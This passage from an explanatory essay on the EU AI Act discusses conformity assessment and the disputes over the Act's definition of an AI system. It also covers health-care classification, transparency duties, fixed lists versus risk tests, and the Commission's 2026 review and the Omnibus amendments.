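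Because this is not a biometric system, the company does the conformity assessment itself. It signs a declaration that the tool complies, adds the CE marking (the EU's sign of conformity), registers the tool in the database, and can then sell it throughout the EU. An employer in Warsaw that buys it does not repeat the assessment, but must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the tool and tell applicants about it. The GDPR and discrimination law still apply.

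A year later the company releases an update that also recommends which employees to promote. Promotion is another listed use and a new purpose for this tool, so the company must assess the tool again before selling the new version. A clearer menu would not require a new assessment, and neither would retraining within limits that the first assessment covered.

If the company had sold the first copy in November 2027, it could have kept selling the original version without any of these steps. Adding the promotion feature would then have brought the tool under the high-risk rules for the first time. For a version intended for public authorities, the company and the authorities using it would have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design never changed.

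## How does she answer those who call the Act too broad or too narrow?

The dispute over the Act's breadth starts with its definition of an AI system, because software outside that definition is subject to neither the bans nor the high-risk rules. The 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software that uses at least one technique from a list and can, for objectives set by humans, produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The list covered three groups of techniques: machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in data; logic- and knowledge-based methods, in which it reasons from facts and rules that people have written down; and statistical approaches. The last group made the definition very broad, because much ordinary business software uses statistics.

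The European Commission's slides for Brazil explain this wording. The definition was to be "as neutral as possible" so that it would also cover techniques not yet developed. The Commission wanted to include all AI, from older symbolic systems to machine learning and hybrids of the two. The list was there for legal certainty, though according to the slides it might need adapting over time. Legal certainty conflicts with the aim of covering future techniques. A company can check a list to see whether the law covers its system today, but a new technique would have stayed outside the law until the Commission added it.

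Orssich told the Brazilian jurists that she had left the Act's definition of AI off her slides because it was so controversial, though the Senate's copy of the deck includes it among the spare slides at the end. She described the definition as very broad and inspired by the work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Negotiators were still fighting over it, she said, but what mattered was which uses the law would regulate and which it would treat as high-risk. Hans Micklitz, a professor of economic law in Florence, spoke later on the same panel. According to the Senate's record, he mentioned 4,000 proposed amendments and serious discussion about whether to target particularly risky practices instead of AI as a whole, since nobody was certain what AI was.

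### Does the definition matter if the law regulates uses?

For most software, Orssich's reply works, because a broad definition costs little where no duties follow from it.

The reply doesn't work for high-risk uses. A tool that rejects benefit claims escapes the rules if it falls outside the definition, however serious the use. Stuart Russell illustrated this problem with his example of the two systems that make identical decisions. He raised it before Orssich spoke, apparently with the Brazilian bill in mind, and added that people could get around the law by using a method that behaves the same way. In his view, what matters for regulation is that an automated system is making a prediction or decision.

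Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, made a similar argument about spreadsheets at the hearing. She argued that a spreadsheet is not AI in itself, but an insurer or a welfare office can use one to exclude people. She wanted a broad definition based on the effect on individuals and society. Joanna Bryson also defended a broad definition in a 2022 article for Wired, when governments were considering a narrower one. She objected to making people's protection depend on the technique a developer chose.

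Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, has made the opposite criticism, that the definition is too broad. Orssich's own case for the Act gives his criticism some force. She argues that features such as opacity and autonomy make existing rules hard to enforce, but a short formula with published weights has neither feature, so her argument supports a narrower definition than the one she was defending. However, simple software can also be secret, and a claimant who never sees the spreadsheet used to decide their case is no better off than one assessed by a neural network.

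### The definition since 2024

The final Act does not list techniques. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers" from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. Inference is the crucial element. According to the preamble, it can come from machine learning or from logic- and knowledge-based methods, but software that only carries out rules written entirely by people does not qualify.

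This wording closely follows the OECD's definition, as revised in November 2023. It refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", whereas the proposal had required objectives set by humans. Russell had seen a danger in the older requirement. The Portuguese record is garbled here, but he seems to have told the Brazilians that people cannot fully specify what a powerful system should aim for, and that safer designs, which allow for this, might fall outside a definition based on fixed human goals. The AI Omnibus, as adopted by the European Parliament and Council, amended other definitions but did not change this one.

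In February 2025 the Commission published non-binding guidelines on what the definition excludes. They exclude basic data processing, such as sorting a database or using a standard spreadsheet, and simple predictions based on averages, such as estimating tomorrow's sales from last month's. They also exclude programs that rely on classical rules of thumb, such as a chess program that searches through possible moves and rates each position with a fixed formula. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, worked in much the same way, so it would probably not be an AI system under the Act, although Russell had said in Brazil that everyone accepted it as AI. The Act still covers expert systems that reason from encoded knowledge, but it no longer aims to cover "all AI", the goal stated on the 2021 slides.

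Many banks score borrowers with logistic regression, a long-established statistical formula that weighs factors such as income and missed payments. Annex III lists credit scoring as high-risk, but the guidelines mention logistic regression among the methods that can fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system. One bank might therefore have to meet all the high-risk requirements for its neural network while a competitor argues that its formula is exempt, even if both reject the same applicant for the same reasons. The technique would then determine which rules apply, although Orssich says that the use is what matters.

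### Is all health care high-risk?

At the SNV event, a listener complained that all of health care seemed to be classed as high-risk, including applications with much less risk, and asked whether the Commission would refine the classification, as medical device law does. Orssich replied, "We are always open to feedback." She pointed to a public consultation that ran until early August 2021 and said that the Commission could take something out if there was a reasonable case for it. Lorenz said that this would be harder once Parliament and Council had dealt with the text.

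She could have given a better answer by correcting the listener's premise that health care is one of the eight fields in Annex III. Medical AI mostly becomes high-risk through the product route, so its classification already depends on the risk classes in medical device law, which is roughly what the listener wanted. Software that plans hospital cleaning shifts is not a medical device. Still, the listener had reason to worry, since device law requires an outside check for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. The final Act also added one health use to Annex III, the triage of emergency patients.

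The industry tried again during the negotiations on the Omnibus. Parliament proposed moving all the product laws in Section A of Annex I, where the AI requirements apply directly, to Section B, which already included cars and aircraft. The Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations* (2026) records that the governments did not support this, objecting that medical devices, toys and lifts would be largely exempt from the high-risk rules "in the foreseeable future". In the end, only machinery moved to Section B. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) calls it unfortunate that medical devices were not moved too.

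Manufacturers of AI medical devices got more time and a promise of less duplication. Under a new Article 2(13), the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties can be limited because product law already offers equal or better protection. The overall level of protection must not fall. A manufacturer that already documents and manages risks under device law might then not have to repeat some of that work. But it will still have to deal with two sets of rules, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* points out (IVDs are diagnostic tests on samples such as blood).

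The Commission itself had gone further in a separate proposal of 16 December 2025 on medical devices. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes the Commission's plan to move these devices to Section B, which would give manufacturers much of what the Council refused in the Omnibus. The Commission has thus been as open to feedback as Orssich said, although the main result so far is a delay.

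### Why is there no general duty of transparency?

Another SNV listener thought the proposal too narrow because it covered only the tip of the pyramid, and asked why it didn't apply a general principle of transparency to many more cases. Orssich answered that the Commission "didn't find that there was that much of a risk". She added that data protection law already had rules on informing people for most of these applications, and that the Commission wanted to balance innovation against the obligations on companies. She again invited feedback.

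Data protection law fills part of the gap. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people how they use their personal data, and to say more when they fully automate a decision with serious effects. But if a letting agency's software ranks applicants for a flat and an employee picks from the top five, the agency can argue that a person made the decision, and the applicant in sixth place may never learn that software ranked her. The EU's Court of Justice made that argument harder to sustain in 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An applicant still has to know about the score before she can use that ruling.

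Indra Spiecker, then a law professor in Frankfurt, raised this problem in Brazil when she spoke directly after Orssich. People must first find out that an AI system has judged them, and Spiecker said that even she, who works closely with computer science, would not know how. She objected that two of the four tiers were basically unregulated, which she considered far too little regulation for a technology that influences customers and decisions so widely. She also found the high-risk rules mostly procedural and recommended more substantive standards. Still, she called the proposal a very important step. The chair closed the panel without questions, and the record contains no reply from Orssich. The closest to a reply is her answer at SNV a year earlier.

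A general duty of transparency would help the rejected tenant, who needs only one fact to complain, but it would do less for someone clicking through notices online. Micklitz told the hearing that only about 5% of people can really assess what they are consenting to, and he blamed the technology's structure more than people's lack of education. If he is even roughly right, another notice would change little, and Spiecker's substantive standards would be the better remedy, though a more expensive one. Bojana Bellamy, who heads the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank, warned the same commission that rules for every decision made with machine learning would overburden companies. She wanted to regulate only decisions with significant or legal effects, and to consider what society loses when it does not use AI.

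The European Parliament came closest to the listener's idea in June 2023, when it voted for general principles, including transparency, for all AI systems. The final Act mentions such principles only in its preamble, as a basis for voluntary codes. The Act does require deployers to inform people about Annex III systems, and it gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to an explanation of the system's role. Neither provision helps the tenant unless her case falls under a listed use.

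### A list or a test?

Some critics object to the use of lists more than to their contents. Ebers criticises the Act's risk categories as closed and fixed in advance. The Act presumes a use is dangerous only if it is listed, whatever the facts of the case. Tiago Cabral, another legal scholar, argues for replacing the list with a test that would classify a system by the risk it actually poses.

The GDPR already works somewhat like this, because an organisation must do an impact assessment whenever its use of data is likely to create a high risk. A test of this kind can catch a dangerous product that no legislator thought of. Its weakness is that the company usually applies the test first, and a company that will have to pay for compliance has a reason to find the risk low. The Act's exemption for listed uses that pose no significant risk has the same weakness. A start-up can at least read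 a list and get a fairly clear answer without hiring many lawyers, which was one of Orssich's concerns.

Tobias Mahler, a law professor at the University of Oslo, argues that the Act has no single method of assessing risk. The Act does use different criteria: whether a product needs an outside check, whether a use is listed in Annex III, and whether a model exceeds the computing threshold for the most powerful models. Some variety is reasonable, since nobody can measure harm to a person's dignity the way they can measure brake failure. But without a common method, it is hard to explain why software that prices health insurance is high-risk and software that prices disability insurance is not.

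Orssich answered the charge of rigidity by saying that the Commission could update the uses on the list. The Commission must check every year whether Annex III or the bans need changing. In its first review, *Bericht gemäß Artikel 112 Absatz 1 der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (COM(2026) 234), published on 20 May 2026, it proposed no additions to Annex III. Most member states thought it was too early for changes because the high-risk rules did not apply yet. The review did not cover the product route or the eight fields, which the Commission does not have to re-examine until August 2028.

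The evidence behind the review is thin. About 20% of the 547 respondents to the Commission's consultation wanted to extend the list of high-risk uses or asked about new fields. The Commission counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, so the result is weak evidence that most respondents support it. The Commission also examined 3,791 incidents from an OECD database, reported between January 2024 and May 2025. Many were outside the scope of the Act or already covered by other laws, but a significant number fell within the fields of Annex III without clearly matching any listed use, especially political disinformation campaigns. The database relies mainly on media reports from around the world, so it cannot measure how often such harm occurs in Europe.

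The Commission decided to keep watching several uses, including tenant screening, debt collection and insurance other than life and health. It also flagged chatbots that offer emotional support. A company that claims its chatbot treats depression will probably have to comply with medical device law, but one that sells a similar product for "wellbeing" may not. The Commission found that most such chatbots match no use in Annex III, unless they have features such as emotion recognition. Since health is not one of the eight fields, the Commission would also find it difficult to add them on its own. The SNV listener had worried that the Act would treat harmless health software as high-risk, but here it may miss software that can harm vulnerable people. A test like the one Cabral favours would give more weight to the chatbot's effect on its users than to how the company describes it.

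The review identified one potential gap in the bans, which did not clearly cover AI that generates sexual deepfakes or child abuse material. The Commission cannot change the bans by itself, so Parliament and Council had to legislate, and did so through the Omnibus within two months. The first major extension of the lists therefore came through ordinary legislation rather than the updating power Orssich had emphasised.
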